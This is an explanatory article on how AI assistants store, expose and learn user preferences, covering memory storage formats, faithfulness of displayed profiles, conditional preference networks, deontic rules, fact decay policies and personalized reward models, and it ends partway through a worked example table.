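# Editable User Models and Learned Preferences in AI Assistants

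## What is a user model, and what makes one editable?

A user model is the information a computer system stores or computes about one person and uses to adapt its behaviour to them. Online shops, music services and tutoring software have kept user models for decades. An AI assistant, such as ChatGPT or Claude, answers requests using a large language model, and its user model may cover the person's goals, tastes, circumstances and standing instructions. An explicit user model consists of statements, rules or labelled values that the person can read and edit. Learned implicit preferences are patterns about the person that a neural network stores in its numbers and that nobody wrote down as statements.

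Early systems described people in structured records of traits, and the computer scientist Judy Kay argued that people should be able to inspect their own user models. Learned lists of numbers then replaced these records in much of the field, as *PRIME* (2025) recounts. Language models have brought readable text back, because a profile in ordinary sentences can go directly into the prompt.

Without a user model, an assistant treats every conversation as its first with the user. OpenAI's *Dreaming*, a 2026 announcement about ChatGPT's memory, compares answers to the same request with and without stored information. In one example, a user wants a plan for a few free days in Singapore after a work trip. Without memory, ChatGPT suggests the standard tour of Marina Bay, Chinatown and Sentosa. With memory, it plans the days around wildlife photography, quiet dinners and strong air conditioning,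 and advises skipping Sentosa. OpenAI chose the examples, but the request mentions neither animals nor air conditioning, so those details must have come from stored information.

Training creates a similar need. Developers tune language models with a reward model, which learns from people's choices to score how much they would prefer a response. If one reward model serves everybody, opposite tastes cancel out. *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization* (2026) gives the example of two users, one who prefers a formal response $y_1$ to a casual response $y_2$ and one who prefers the reverse. For the same prompt $x$, the shared model gives both responses about the same score, $r(x,y_1) \approx r(x,y_2)$, which satisfies neither user.

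*Inferring Hidden User Models from the Behavior of Personalized LLM Agents* (Li, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) counts a representation as part of the user model because of its role in decisions, whatever its format. By this definition, a stored preference is not part of the user model if the assistant never retrieves it, or retrieves it and gives the same answer it would have given anyway. Memory is the information from past interactions that an assistant stores outside its weights (the numbers that training sets inside the network) and brings into later conversations. It therefore overlaps with the user model but is not identical to it.

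### Stated or inferred, readable or unreadable

Suppose a user asking about dinner says once, "I'm leaning towards eating less meat." The assistant can save the remark nearly verbatim. It can also infer that the user worries about cholesterol or the climate, though the user mentioned neither.

Monteiro, Sanna and colleagues (2026), in *When Are LLM Inferences Acceptable?*, distinguish two hops. The first extracts facts that the user explicitly gave, which deployed systems call memories. The second uses general knowledge about the world to derive something further from those facts. In their example, Alice asks for help with an email requesting sick leave. She has told the assistant nothing about her workplace role, her relationship with her manager or her medical history, yet a language model can plausibly guess at all three.

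People often confuse this distinction with whether a person can read what the system stored. The two are independent, and all four combinations occur.

| | Readable | Unreadable |
|---|---|---|
| The user stated it | A saved note: "Leaning towards eating less meat" | The remark, absorbed into weights through training |
| The system inferred it | A saved note: "May be worried about cholesterol, 40% confident" | A list of numbers computed from the recipes the user opened |

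Monteiro and colleagues adapted the earlier General User Models design into a research tool that writes inferences about a person in plain English. For example, it can produce "May feel work pressure while sick" from a sick-leave request, with a confidence of 78% and a link to the messages the inference is based on.

A user's statements can also become unreadable when a model is trained on them. According to OpenAI's help page *Memory in ChatGPT*, the company may train models on chats from personal accounts unless the user turns this off. One remark about meat among millions of chats probably leaves no usable trace of its author in a general model. The effect is stronger where a developer fine-tunes a small add-on to the weights for each user, because the remark then shapes a component that belongs to that person alone, though nobody could find the remark in it. So a user may be able to delete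 a wrong guess in seconds but be unable to edit an accurate record of something they said.

### Seven places to keep a preference

Hu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Memory in the Age of AI Agents*, sort storage into three forms: discrete units such as text outside the model, the model's parameters, and its hidden states. They describe the discrete units as typically transparent and easy to edit. For a user who wants to know what is on file, a finer scale is more useful. From most to least readable, it runs roughly like this:

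1. Instructions the user writes. The user chose every word, so there is nothing to decipher.
2. A list of saved facts. Each entry is a short statement that the user asked the assistant to keep, or that the assistant kept unprompted.
3. A memory summary, which is a readable overview, written by the assistant, of what its memory holds about the user. It is pleasant to read, but condensing leaves things out, as OpenAI's help page acknowledges of ChatGPT's own summary.
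4. Searchable chat history. Every word is legible, but few people will reread three years of conversations, and rereading would not reveal which passages the assistant will retrieve tonight. Radlinski, Balog and colleagues (2022), in *On Natural Language User Profiles for Transparent and Scrutable Recommendation*, call a description scrutable when it is short and clear enough for someone to review and edit directly. Chat history fails on length alone.
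5. A user embedding, a list of numbers that stands for one user inside a model. Users with similar preferences get nearby positions, as *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) explains. The compression can be severe: Li and colleagues mention a system that squeezes 50 recorded events into 16 vectors.
6. A personal reward model. *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization* (2025) builds one as a weighted sum, $r_i(x,y)=\sum_{j=1}^{J}\lambda_i^{j}\,\phi^{j}(x,y)$. The functions $\phi^{j}$ score a response $y$ to a prompt $x$ and are common to all users; the weights $\lambda_i^{j}$ record how much user $i$ cares about each score. Training produces the shared functions, so a weight of 0.8 on the third one need not correspond to anything with a name.
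7. The activations of a general model, meaning the numbers a network computes while it processes a conversation. Here nobody set out to build a user model. Chen, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI*, trained probes (small classifiers) to read a user's age, gender, education and socioeconomic status from the activations of an open chatbot. They displayed the results beside the chat with percentages and controls.

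The order of the last three is arguable, since a few reward weights may be easier to understand than a long embedding. Users can't read any of the three as sentences unless someone builds a tool to translate them.

Developers have reasons to store user models in forms other than text. *Beyond Retrieval* (2026) points out that personalisation through text in the prompt depends on retrieving the right history and on how the prompt is worded. Its own method represents the user as learned numbers placed before the prompt. *MAPLE* (2026) describes knowledge in weights as seamless and knowledge in hidden states as efficient, though knowledge in hidden states is usually lost when the session ends. It also lists the advantages of text that matter to the person described: the stored content is visible, the person can correct or delete it, and anyone puzzled by an answer can check what the system retrieved.

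### One remark, stored three ways

Written as a rule, the remark about meat might become "When suggesting dinner, put a meatless dish first." The user can see the whole instruction and reword it, limit it to weekdays or delete it. But the rule treats the matter as settled, even though "leaning towards" described someone who had not decided.

Losses of this kind are common. Memory systems are designed for brevity, and *Explicit, Not Longer* (2026) argues that this encourages the loss of hedges, attributions and dates. It cites an earlier study by Kwon in which 55% of memory entries drawn from conversational hearsay lost the signs of how reliable the claim was, compared with 7% of those drawn from business email. Hearsay is not quite the same as a user's own indecision, but the words that mark either one are equally easy to cut.

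As a sentence with a confidence value, the entry might read "Wants to eat less meat; confidence 0.7; from the chat of 3 March." The user now sees a claim, a number and the claim's provenance, which is the record of the message or event it came from. A system could let the user correct all three. The number could measure how sure the system is that the user has this wish, or how strong the wish is. These are different, because a system can be quite certain that a user is undecided. Anyone who edits the 0.7 needs to know which of the two it measures.

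The third version is a shift in a vector. Jumle (2026), in *What Survives When Activation Steering Is Used as Memory*, built such a store for two small language models. The procedure runs the model twice on the same follow-up message, say a request for dinner ideas: once after the user's remark, and once with a reference text (or nothing) in its place. It then subtracts one set of internal states from the other:

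$$\Delta=\sum_t w_t\,(h_t^{\text{with}}-h_t^{\text{ref}})$$

Here $h_t$ is the model's internal state at the $t$-th word fragment of the follow-up, and the weights $w_t$ add up to one. When a later conversation turns to a similar topic, the system multiplies the stored shift by a strength $\alpha$ and adds the result to the model's state, which influences its replies.

A user who opened this file would find a long row of numbers, none of them labelled "meat". They could make only two crude changes, deleting the shift or turning $\alpha$ up or down. The shift also has a weak effect. Jumle used a language model to score replies from −1 (against the user's trait) to +1 (in line with it). At $\alpha=1$, stored leanings such as "I'm vegetarian" moved the average score by 0.20 on the smaller model and 0.11 on the larger one. The same statements placed in the prompt as text moved it by 0.72 and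 0.81. At $\alpha=2$, the scoring model judged 61% of the smaller model's replies and 41% of the larger model's replies incoherent.

More strangely, Jumle could reverse a dislike. When it stored "I can't stand jazz music" by subtracting the opposite statement, replies moved away from jazz. When it subtracted similar statements about other genres, or nothing at all, replies moved towards jazz, because the stored preference kept the topic but lost the attitude. Storing a wish to eat less meat plausibly carries the same risk. The assistant might start recommending steak, and the user couldn't see the error in the stored numbers.

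### Reading, editing, auditing and contesting

Reading a user model means seeing what it contains, and editing means changing it. For numerical forms, *Neural Representations as New Modes of Interactivity* (Huang, Yeh and colleagues, 2026) separates editing from steering. An edit is a targeted change to a representation or a parameter, whereas steering pushes behaviour along a continuous scale, as adjusting $\alpha$ does. The paper also surveys existing interfaces to model internals and finds that most serve expert auditors and few support lay users.

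Auditing here means that users check what an assistant's model of them contains and how the assistant uses it. Reading the entries is not enough. A user may read "wants to eat less meat" and still not know whether that entry is why the assistant left a steakhouse off the list for a client dinner. To find out, the user needs both provenance, which links the entry to the original message, and a way to trace which answers the entry affected.

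Contesting means disputing a belief or a decision and having someone reconsider it. A user who owns the text file has little need to do this, because they can overwrite the file. Users need it when the belief is stored in model weights, when a company holds the belief and disagrees with them, or when the belief is true but they object to how it is used. Monteiro and colleagues showed 18 regular ChatGPT users inferences drawn from their own chats. One participant wanted to tell the system that it had wrongly inferred a habit from a single request. Others were content for an accurate inference to exist but wanted to restrict who else could use it, which a delete button does not allow.

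*HEAMS* (Goel, Lavoie and colleagues, 2026), a set of tests for memory systems, uses the term "user sovereignty" for the degree to which users can see, control and govern a memory system. Governing includes setting standing policies, such as requiring the system to ask before it keeps anything about health. The tests cover reporting, correction, deletion and obedience to rules about what to keep, but not yet whether a system asks permission when the user has told it to.

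### Faithfulness

All four powers depend on faithfulness, the degree to which the displayed user model is the one that drives the assistant's behaviour. If the display is only a by-product, editing it doesn't change what the assistant does.

Radlinski and colleagues proposed a recommender that works only from a text summary of the user. This design is meant to ensure that the summary is faithful, since there is no second, hidden profile. The text may come from the user or from the system's inferences. In their example, a system turns film ratings into a summary that includes a dislike of romantic comedies. The user edits it to allow the more refined ones, and *Roman Holiday* appears among the recommendations.

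A recommender can work solely from a written profile and still not be usefully editable. In *Reproducing Transparent and Scrutable Recommendations*, Mamie and van den Bergh (2026) re-ran a recommender whose only information about the user is such a profile. They changed a profile from romantic comedies to crime and mystery thrillers and had the system score 330 film and television titles, 110 each from romance, action and crime. Predicted ratings rose by 0.070 on average, with no significant difference between the genres, and the crime titles' share of the top 50 went from 28% to 30%. The edit changed the model's output, but the user would have seen practically the same list. Mamie and van den Bergh attribute this to training. The model had learned to predict ratings, and it used the profile mostly to raise or lower all of a user's scores together, and hardly at all to match the user with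 particular titles.

Goel and colleagues require a memory system to report its stored entries completely and without fabrication. A system can meet this requirement without being faithful, because faithfulness depends on whether the display matches the assistant's behaviour. An assistant could list every entry correctly but use only half of them.

Probes that predict user attributes from a chatbot's activations may not be detecting a user model. Chen and colleagues' probes identified user attributes with accuracies above 90%, but *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) found that the surface wording of the conversations predicts every attribute almost as well, without any pretrained language model. The accuracies therefore leave open whether the chatbot holds a user model. A dashboard built on such probes might display a correct guess about the user that the assistant never uses.

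Most production systems combine several forms of storage, according to *MAPLE*. An assistant might hold the remark about meat in a saved list, in the original chat and in an embedding. Deleting it from the list leaves the other copies in place. A lentil recipe the following week would be weak evidence that the assistant still uses the remark, since it might suggest lentils to anybody. To learn whether the deletion took effect, the user would have to make the same request several times with the remark stored and several times without it, and compare the answers.

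## How can goals and rules be written down for an assistant?

Judy Kay's approach stores evidence about a person and draws conclusions only when a program needs them. *The um toolkit for cooperative user modelling* (Kay, 1994) describes how such models were used by coaching programs that taught people more about their text editor and by an adviser that picked films from a database. Users could open their own model and check that it was right.

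In *Scrutability for Personalised Interfaces*, Kay (2001) imagined Jane, who reads a personalised electronic newspaper and wonders why it predicts she will like a story about a Flipper film. Perhaps she rated several films about animals highly, or ordered some from an online service. She can find that out only if the system recorded those events.

Personis, a later framework in the same line of work, has two basic operations, *tell* and *ask*. According to Personis' *Introduction*, an application that obtains information about the user uses *tell* to add it to the model. The model records the time, source and type of evidence with the item, and appends it to a list for the relevant attribute. Personis calculates a value for the attribute only when an application uses *ask* to request it. A filter then selects the evidence that the application is allowed to access, and a function called a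 resolver works out the value.

Suppose the list for "attitude to meat" holds the user's remark about eating less meat and a later report that the user opened a steak recipe. The default resolver in Personis' *Application Program Interface* uses the most recent item, so it would return that the user wants steak. A resolver that counts only explicit statements would give the opposite answer. The framework allows such disagreement, and an application can choose among the resolvers available to it.

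The user can therefore either remove the steak recipe because it was for a guest, or keep it and change how the system interprets it. Kay and Kummerfeld (2023), in *From data to personal user models for life-long, life-wide learners*, want users to have both kinds of control. But users can't dispute an entry if they don't understand what it's called. Kay, in *Learner Control*, gives the example of a pupil who opens a model of their mathematics and finds an entry called "minuend", a word they may not know.

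### Preferences that depend on the company

A user who eats less meat at home may still want steak at dinner with a client. *CP-nets* (Boutilier, Brafman and colleagues, 2004) introduced the conditional preference network, a format for preferences of this kind. It is a diagram in which arrows run to each variable from its parents, the other variables that affect the user's preference about it. Each variable has a table that ranks its values for each combination of its parents' values. Each ranking holds "all else being equal", so "lentils before steak" compares only dinners that are otherwise identical.

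| Condition | Preference |
|---|---|
| Family at the table | lentils ≻ steak |
| Client at the table | steak ≻ lentils |
| Main course is lentils | white wine ≻ red wine |
| Main course is steak | red wine ≻ white wine |

With the family at the table, three comparisons settle the whole order. If the main course is lentils, white wine beats red. If the wine is red either way, lentils beat steak. If the main course is steak, red beats white. Together they give:

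$$\text{lentils, white} \succ \text{lentils, red} \succ \text{steak, red} \succ \text{steak, white}$$

With a client, the same reasoning gives:

$$\text{steak, red} \succ \text{steak, white} \succ \text{lentils, white} \succ \text{lentils, red}$$

At the family table, lentils with the wrong wine rank above steak with the right wine, although the user never said that food matters more than wine. The arrow from food to wine produces this ranking, because a parent's preference always outranks its child's. Boutilier and colleagues found this somewhat surprising. A user who cared most about matching food and wine would need a different net.

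The company at the table has to stay outside the ranking, as a fixed fact about the evening. Suppose instead that the net treated it as one more variable, and that the user had no preference between family and client, all else being equal. Then:

$$\text{family, lentils} \succ \text{family, steak} \sim \text{client, steak} \succ \text{client, lentils} \sim \text{family, lentils}$$

A dinner of lentils with the family would be better than itself, which is a contradiction. Boutilier and colleagues derive the same contradiction with abstract variables and warn against declaring indifference about a variable that other preferences depend on.

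Finding the best available dinner is quick. The program goes from parents to children and picks the top value each time. If the kitchen has run out of lentils, the program fixes the main course as steak and chooses red wine. Comparing two arbitrary outcomes can be far slower. *Reasoning about soft constraints and conditional preferences* (2009) notes that the problem is NP-hard even in nets without loops, meaning that no known method is fast in every case. Some comparisons have no answer. If a user prefers near restaurants to far ones and, separately, cheap ones to expensive ones, the net doesn't settle whether a cheap, far restaurant beats an expensive, near one.

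### Must, may and must not

A norm states what someone must, may or must not do. If every dish on a menu contains nuts, an assistant applying a preference against nuts can still suggest one, perhaps the dish with the fewest. But under the norm "never suggest a dish with nuts", it has nothing to suggest and should say so.

Whether a rule catches a problem depends on what the system knows. Under the definitions in *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* (2026), a conditional norm becomes active when its condition follows from the system's knowledge. An agent violates an active obligation if the required fact does not follow from that knowledge, and violates a prohibition if the forbidden fact does. The difference is serious for someone with an allergy. A ban on nuts would allow a dish with no ingredient list, because the system can't derive that the dish contains nuts. An obligation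 to establish that each dish is free of nuts would rule it out.

*Modeling Contrary-to-Duty with CP-nets* (Calegari, Loreggia and colleagues, 2020) represents norms in preference networks by treating an obligation as a preference for compliance over violation, all else being equal. The paper's example is a town that bans dogs but requires anyone who has a dog to put up a fence. Standard deontic logic, the textbook logic of obligation and permission, can't express the second rule. It counts something as obligatory only if it holds in every ideal world, and the town's ideal worlds contain neither dogs nor fences. A preference ranking can express the rule by placing no dog first, a dog with a fence second, and a dog without a fence last. An instruction such as "don't book flights before eight, but if you do, book a taxi too" has the same form. A drawback of this approach is that it represents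 breaking a rule as choosing a less preferred option.

In one example, a town explicitly permits cats but has no rule about bobcats. One resident takes the silence as permission, but the mayor disagrees. Calegari and colleagues represent explicit permission as indifference between two outcomes, and silence as the absence of any comparison between them. An assistant may similarly have no rule about sharing the user's calendar, so its developers have to choose whether it treats silence as permission by default.

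Rules can also collide. Standard deontic logic excludes this from the start with an axiom that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Deontic Logic* labels "No Conflicts". Users who add instructions over several years will not obey that axiom. *Reasoning and Planning with Dynamically Changing Norms* (2026) resolves collisions by scope and order. Applied to an assistant that handles email, its theorems give these results, where Ana is one of the clients:

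| Earlier rule | Later rule | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Never email clients at weekends | You may email Ana on Saturdays | The ban stands, with an exception for Ana |
| You may email Ana on Saturdays | Never email clients at weekends | The permission disappears |
| Answer every client the same day | Don't answer clients on public holidays | The duty stands, except on holidays |

The holiday exception holds whichever rule came first, but reversing the order of the two rules about Ana reverses the result. A user who adds the general ban months after the permission may not realise that it cancels the permission, and a settings page that lists rules without dates would not show which came later.

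### Profiles in ordinary sentences

Most users can correct a paragraph, but few will draw a network or think about the scope of a prohibition. Radlinski and colleagues proposed a recommender that summarises a user's ratings, reviews or past behaviour in a text of limited length, then recommends from that text alone. The limit is a compromise, because a longer text captures more about the user but takes more effort to check.

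In one invented example, a user has liked musicals, a monster truck show and a beer festival. The system's summary mentions "beer events", and it recommends a Heineken brewery tour. The user adds that they brew their own beer and enjoy microbreweries, and that they like outdoor markets on sunny days but wouldn't travel far for one. The new recommendations include a tour with the small brewer Mikkeller and a local farmers' market. The sentence about markets contains a condition and a trade-off, which a preference network would need several variables to represent. But the sentence doesn't specify how far is "far", so the recommender has to guess.

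Shaikh, Horvitz and colleagues (2025), in *Creating General User Models from Computer Use*, let the computer gather the material itself. Their system works in this order:

1. *Observe.* Software captures screenshots and notifications, and a model that handles images and text transcribes them.
2. *Audit.* A language model blocks material that the user probably wouldn't want recorded, such as a banking password.
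3. *Propose.* A language model explains what the observation suggests about the user, writes a sentence and rates its confidence from 1 to 10. A visible wedding invitation supports "User is invited to friend's wedding" with full confidence. "User needs to buy or rent a suit" gets 0.4 after rescaling.
4. *Retrieve.* A search finds older sentences on the same subject.
5. *Revise.* The language model rewrites old and new sentences together and sets a new confidence value.

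The paper's first author gave an example of revision. The system had stored one sentence saying that he looked at ice cream recipes while writing and another saying that he sent such recipes to a colleague during a meeting, each with a confidence of 6. It merged them into "User is regularly distracted by ice cream recipes", with a confidence of 10. The merged sentence is broader and less flattering than its sources. Personis would have kept the two events separate and let each application interpret them. This system stores the interpretation, but it keeps the supporting observations attached and lets the user edit or delete the sentence.

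Shaikh and colleagues tested the system on the last 200 emails of each of 18 people. Participants judged 76% of its sentences correct, including every sentence they saw at the highest confidence. Without the retrieval step, accuracy was about the same, at 73%, but the error in the confidence values rose from 0.17 to 0.36 (zero is perfect). Looking up older sentences therefore mainly makes the confidence values more accurate. Misleading emails can still easily cause errors. One participant found a sentence about their interests, rated with fairly high confidence, that came from a phishing email.

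### A lifetime for each kind of fact

"User is eating ice cream" should expire sooner than "User is a Ph.D. student". The General User Model has a language model choose a decay value $\alpha$ for each sentence, and multiplies the sentence's relevance by $e^{-2\alpha t}$ after $t$ days. A higher value means *faster* decay in this formula, yet the paper's examples assign 1.0 to the Ph.D. student sentence, which should fade slowly, and 0.6 to a passing software bug. At 1.0, the student's occupation would lose 86% of its relevance in a day. A user who found this number on a settings page could easily change it in the wrong direction.

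*Fortunate Recall* (Mullick and Tüzün, 2026) replaces the separate guesses with eleven fixed categories. A language model assigns each fact to one or more categories, and each category has a half-life, the time it takes a fact's weight to halve. The last column below follows from the half-lives alone; in the full system, facts that come up often last longer.

| Category | Half-life | Weight left after 18 days |
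|---|---|---|
| Identity | 19 days | 52% |
| Health | 12 days | 35% |
| Preferences and habits | 6 days | 13% |
| Logistics | 4 days | 4% |

These lifetimes look very short for a person's occupation or diet. They affect a fact's rank in a search, but an old fact can still come first if nothing competes with it. The exact figures also matter little for ten of the eleven categories, where Mullick and Tüzün retrieved nearly the same facts when they multiplied the decay rate by anything from a quarter to four.

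Fading is only one of the policies. Deadlines gain weight as they approach, then expire. A new fact can replace an old one about the same attribute, so "moved to London" overrides "lives in Istanbul", but "thinking about moving to London" does not. Replacement is riskier for tastes. In one of the paper's examples, "Likes sushi" supersedes "Likes pizza", although many people like both.

To find out what the categories add, Mullick and Tüzün swapped them for rules about age and replacement that treat all facts alike. On their own test of 516 questions, the share of correct answers did not change significantly, but the share of invented answers rose from 12% to 24%. So the categories seem to help more with preventing invented answers than with finding the right fact.

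### Rules a program checks and rules a model reads

An assistant can apply a stored rule in two ways. A program can test each proposed action against the rule, or a language model can read it in its prompt and try to comply.

Personis includes a simple version of the program check. A developer attaches a rule to an attribute, the framework tests it whenever new evidence arrives, and a match triggers an action. *Modeling Deontic Modal Logic in ASP* (2025) writes obligations and prohibitions as constraints in answer set programming, in which a computer searches for solutions that break none of the constraints. A ban on nuts written this way always removes every plan that includes a dish containing them, however the user phrases the request. But somebody has to label the dishes and turn "nothing heavy before a flight" into conditions that a program can test.

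A language model can read that sentence as written, but may misread it. *Normative Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025) tests models on inferences where formal logic and ordinary usage differ. Told "you may take the train or the bus", most people conclude that they may take the train, but standard deontic logic does not support that step. It does allow the step from "you must post the letter" to "you must post the letter or burn it", which most people reject. A program built on that logic could therefore apply a rule correctly and still get the user's meaning wrong, whereas a model might follow either reading. *Deontological Keyword Bias* (2025) examines how words such as "must" can affect a model's judgement of what is obligatory. An assistant might therefore treat "you must try this place" in a user's note as an obligation.

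In the email study by Shaikh and colleagues, no sentence repeated a card number, phone number or address, which a program can check. But participants flagged 7 of 180 sentences as breaches of their privacy, even though a language model had already screened the material. One person was surprised to see friends named. A search for digits would not catch that, and the language model missed it too.

*Fortunate Recall* combines the methods. A language model labels each fact, and fixed formulas handle the rest, including how fast the fact fades. The model can still misread a fact when labeling it. If it files "vegetarian since childhood" under preferences instead of identity, the fact will fade about three times as fast, even though the arithmetic is correct. A program suits spending limits and allergies, because their conditions are easy to state and mistakes are serious, while a model suits matters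 of taste.

### What people cannot or will not write

Someone has to supply the content for all these formats. Boutilier and colleagues doubted that ordinary users would have the patience, or sometimes the ability, to give detailed preferences. Kay and Kummerfeld add that people have limited self-awareness, so their answers may not match what they do. For example, someone may sincerely report eating less meat but order steak every Friday. Such a mismatch doesn't prove the statement wrong. Radlinski and colleagues see it as an advantage of written profiles that people can state aspirations their past behaviour would hide.

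An assistant can learn more of a user's preferences by asking better questions. Radlinski and colleagues cite earlier findings that people express preferences more easily about groups of items than about single ones, so "Do you like courtroom dramas?" should work better than a request to rate twenty films. Drawing on the idea of preference networks, the assistant could also ask "What would change your answer?" A user who is asked this about lentils might mention an exception for clients, and the assistant would then know about it before the client dinner.

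A list of rules can't include every exception. A preference that depends on five yes-or-no conditions already needs 32 rows to cover every combination, and real situations involve more than five conditions. One remedy is to let people test their rules. Kay proposed that users should be able to change the system's model of them, see what the system does differently, and undo the change. For example, a user could enter an imaginary client dinner and see whether the assistant suggests the steakhouse again.

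Upkeep is the most stubborn problem. Radlinski and colleagues argue that inspecting and changing a profile must take minimal effort, and that long keyword lists fail on this point. A system can do most of the writing by drafting entries for the user to approve, as both their proposal and the General User Model make possible. Each request for approval is an interruption, however, and Shaikh and colleagues' rule for when an assistant should interrupt with a suggestion would apply here too. If $p$ is the probability that the user finds the interruption useful, $B$ its benefit, $C_{FP}$ the cost of a needless interruption and $C_{FN}$ the cost of staying silent when the user would have wanted to hear, then interrupting pays when

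$$p > \frac{C_{FP}}{B + C_{FP} + C_{FN}}$$

The assistant should ask about a possible nut allergy even when it is fairly unsure, because $C_{FN}$ is high, but it can wait to ask about a possible fondness for jazz. Shaikh and colleagues found that too many suggestions passed the test, which evaluates each one separately, so they capped suggestions at one a minute. Draft entries would need a much stricter limit, perhaps a short weekly batch with allergies listed first.

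## How does an assistant learn preferences that nobody wrote down?

Someone who would never write "keep answers short" may still pick the shorter of two replies every time. Developers turn such choices into numbers with the Bradley-Terry model, a formula for paired comparisons that dates from 1952. It gives each reply $y$ to a prompt $x$ a score $r(x,y)$. The probability that a person prefers reply A to reply B then depends only on the gap between the two scores:

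$$P(A \succ B)=\sigma\big(r(x,A)-r(x,B)\big),\qquad \sigma(t)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-t}}$$

The logistic function $\sigma$ turns any gap between two scores into a number between 0 and 1. Equal scores give 0.50, a lead of 1 gives 0.73 and a lead of 2 gives 0.88. Adding the same amount to both scores doesn't change the result, so a score has no meaning on its own.

A reward model's scores come from a neural network, which training adjusts until it makes people's actual choices probable. Cai, Li and colleagues (2026), in *One Adapts to Any*, write the quantity that training minimises as

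$$\mathcal{L}=-\sum \log \sigma\big(r(x,y^{+})-r(x,y^{-})\big)$$

where $y^{+}$ is the reply the person chose and $y^{-}$ the one they rejected. If the network gave the chosen reply a probability of 0.88, that pair adds 0.13 to the total. If it gave the chosen reply 0.12, the pair adds 2.13, so confident mistakes cause the largest corrections.

The finished reward model can shape the assistant's replies in two ways. In reinforcement learning, the assistant writes replies, the reward model scores them, and training shifts the assistant's weights towards replies that score well. In best-of-$n$ sampling, the assistant writes several candidate replies with its weights unchanged, and the user sees only the one that scores highest. Best-of-$n$ suits personalisation because everyone can share one assistant while the scoring differs from person to person.

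### A few weights for each person

*Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features* (Barreto, Dumoulin and colleagues, 2025) quantifies the problem with using one reward model for everybody. If 51% of users prefer one of two answers to a subjective question, always giving that answer disappoints the other 49% every time, while alternating between the answers in proportion to their support disappoints everybody about half the time.

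A separate reward model for each user would typically need thousands of choices from that user. *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization* gets by with far fewer, because for each user it estimates only a handful of weights on the shared scoring functions. The method works like this:

1. Many people judge the same pairs of replies, which gives a table with a row for each person and a column for each pair.
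2. An algorithm searches for scoring functions and personal weights that together reproduce the table.
3. The developers freeze the scoring functions. A new user compares some pairs, and logistic regression, a standard statistical method, estimates that user's weights.
4. After each answer, the system picks the next pair so that the plausible weights for this user disagree about it as much as possible. In the paper's tests, 15 questions chosen this way worked as well as more than 40 random ones.
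5. The weights steer the assistant's replies, with no retraining.

Barreto and colleagues independently arrived at the same design and call the shared functions reward features. They found that the features must be learned from data that records who made each choice. Fitting personal weights to the features of an ordinary reward model, which was trained on everyone's choices pooled together, worked no better than not personalising. In their theory, having many raters is also better than having many choices per rater, because with a fixed number of raters, some error remains however many pairs each one judges.

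Another approach infers a latent vector, a list of numbers that nobody observes directly. In variational preference learning (VPL), a network converts a few of the user's choices into a user embedding, which the reward model takes as an extra input. *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization* combines this with reward factorization. Its network produces a range for each number instead of a single value, and the ranges determine the user's weights. The ranges should be narrow for someone who always picks concise replies and wide for someone whose choices are inconsistent.

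Embeddings can also come from ordinary conversation. Wang, Lizhanhao and colleagues (2026), in *UPSHIFT*, use follow-up requests such as "make it shorter" or "show the derivation". They record the model's internal state $h_{s,0}$ during its first reply in session $s$ and its state $h_{s,1}$ during the revised reply, then average the differences over the user's $S$ sessions:

$$v_u=\frac{1}{S}\sum_{s=1}^{S}\,(h_{s,1}-h_{s,0})$$

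Adding a multiple of $v_u$ to the model's state steers its later replies. Jumle's stored shifts use similar arithmetic, but each came from a single remark. Averaging over sessions should cancel what was specific to one conversation and keep what the user asks for repeatedly.

In the tests, the best version raised the smaller model's Elo rating (a score based on wins and losses) from 1364 to 1605. On the usual Elo scale, that gap means winning about four comparisons in five. But Wang and colleagues simulated all 40 users from public LinkedIn profiles, which describe careers rather than preferences about replies. A language model given the same profiles judged the comparisons, so its judgments were partly guesses about what someone with that career would like.

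### How many choices, and how accurate?

Most of these methods ask a new user for 3 to 30 comparisons. *P-GenRM* (2026) found that accuracy rose up to the third comparison and then levelled off on data from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare chatbots. Cai and colleagues used PRISM, a collection of conversations in which people from many countries rated models' replies.

| Source | Comparisons from a new user | Result | Users |
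|---|---|---|---|
| *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization* | 5, 10, 20 | Personalised reply wins 77%, 83%, 85% of the time | Simulated |
| The same | 15 | Personalised reply beats GPT-4o's default 67% of the time | 28 volunteers |
| Barreto and colleagues | 10 | Predicts about 70% of choices | Simulated |
| *P-GenRM* | 1, 2, 3, 4 | Predicts 60%, 65%, 73%, 73% of choices | Chatbot Arena |
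| Cai and colleagues | Those in about 3 conversations | Predicts 65% of choices | PRISM |

Random guessing would score 50% in every row. The simulated users are easier to learn than real ones. In the reward factorization tests, a language model simulated users with just two traits each, such as a liking for brevity. Barreto and colleagues' users each liked or disliked 13 measurable features of a text, such as its length or number of adverbs, and their preferences never changed.

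On PRISM, the best personal model predicted 65.3% of choices, only slightly more than the 64.4% predicted by a single Bradley-Terry model for everybody. Most of the other personal methods did no better than the shared model. Even with 50 comparisons from each new user, the best personal model gained only about two points on a set of Reddit summaries. These models therefore predict a real person's choices mostly from patterns common to people in general.

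For the tenth of PRISM users with the least accurate predictions, even the best method predicted only about 38% of choices correctly. Each user had only about three conversations left for testing, so some would fall below 50% by chance alone. The low score therefore doesn't necessarily mean that the model learned the opposite of their preferences.

People are also inconsistent in their preferences. For *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people judged 75 pairs of replies to their own ChatGPT queries, then judged the same pairs again three days later. They chose the same reply 68% of the time overall, 74% when they had first called one reply much better, and 59% when they had first called it slightly better.

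This gives a rough ceiling on any predictor's accuracy. Suppose a person picks their usual favourite with probability $p$ each time, independently. Two of their answers then agree with probability $p^2+(1-p)^2$, which equals 0.68 when $p=0.8$. Even a perfect model of these ten people would therefore predict only about 80% of their choices. If PRISM's users are similar, a predictor that scores 65% can improve by only about 15 points.

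### One choice, three explanations

Suppose a user picks a reply that is both shorter and more formal than the alternative. If we score each reply for brevity and formality, the difference between the two might be (1, 1). A user with weights $(w_1,w_2)$ picks this reply with probability $\sigma(w_1+w_2)$. Here are three possible users, with their predicted choices on this pair and on another where the shorter reply is the less formal one:

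| Weights (brevity, formality) | Picks the shorter, more formal reply | Picks the shorter, less formal reply |
|---|---|---|
| (2, 0): cares only about brevity | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| (0, 2): cares only about formality | 0.88 | 0.12 |
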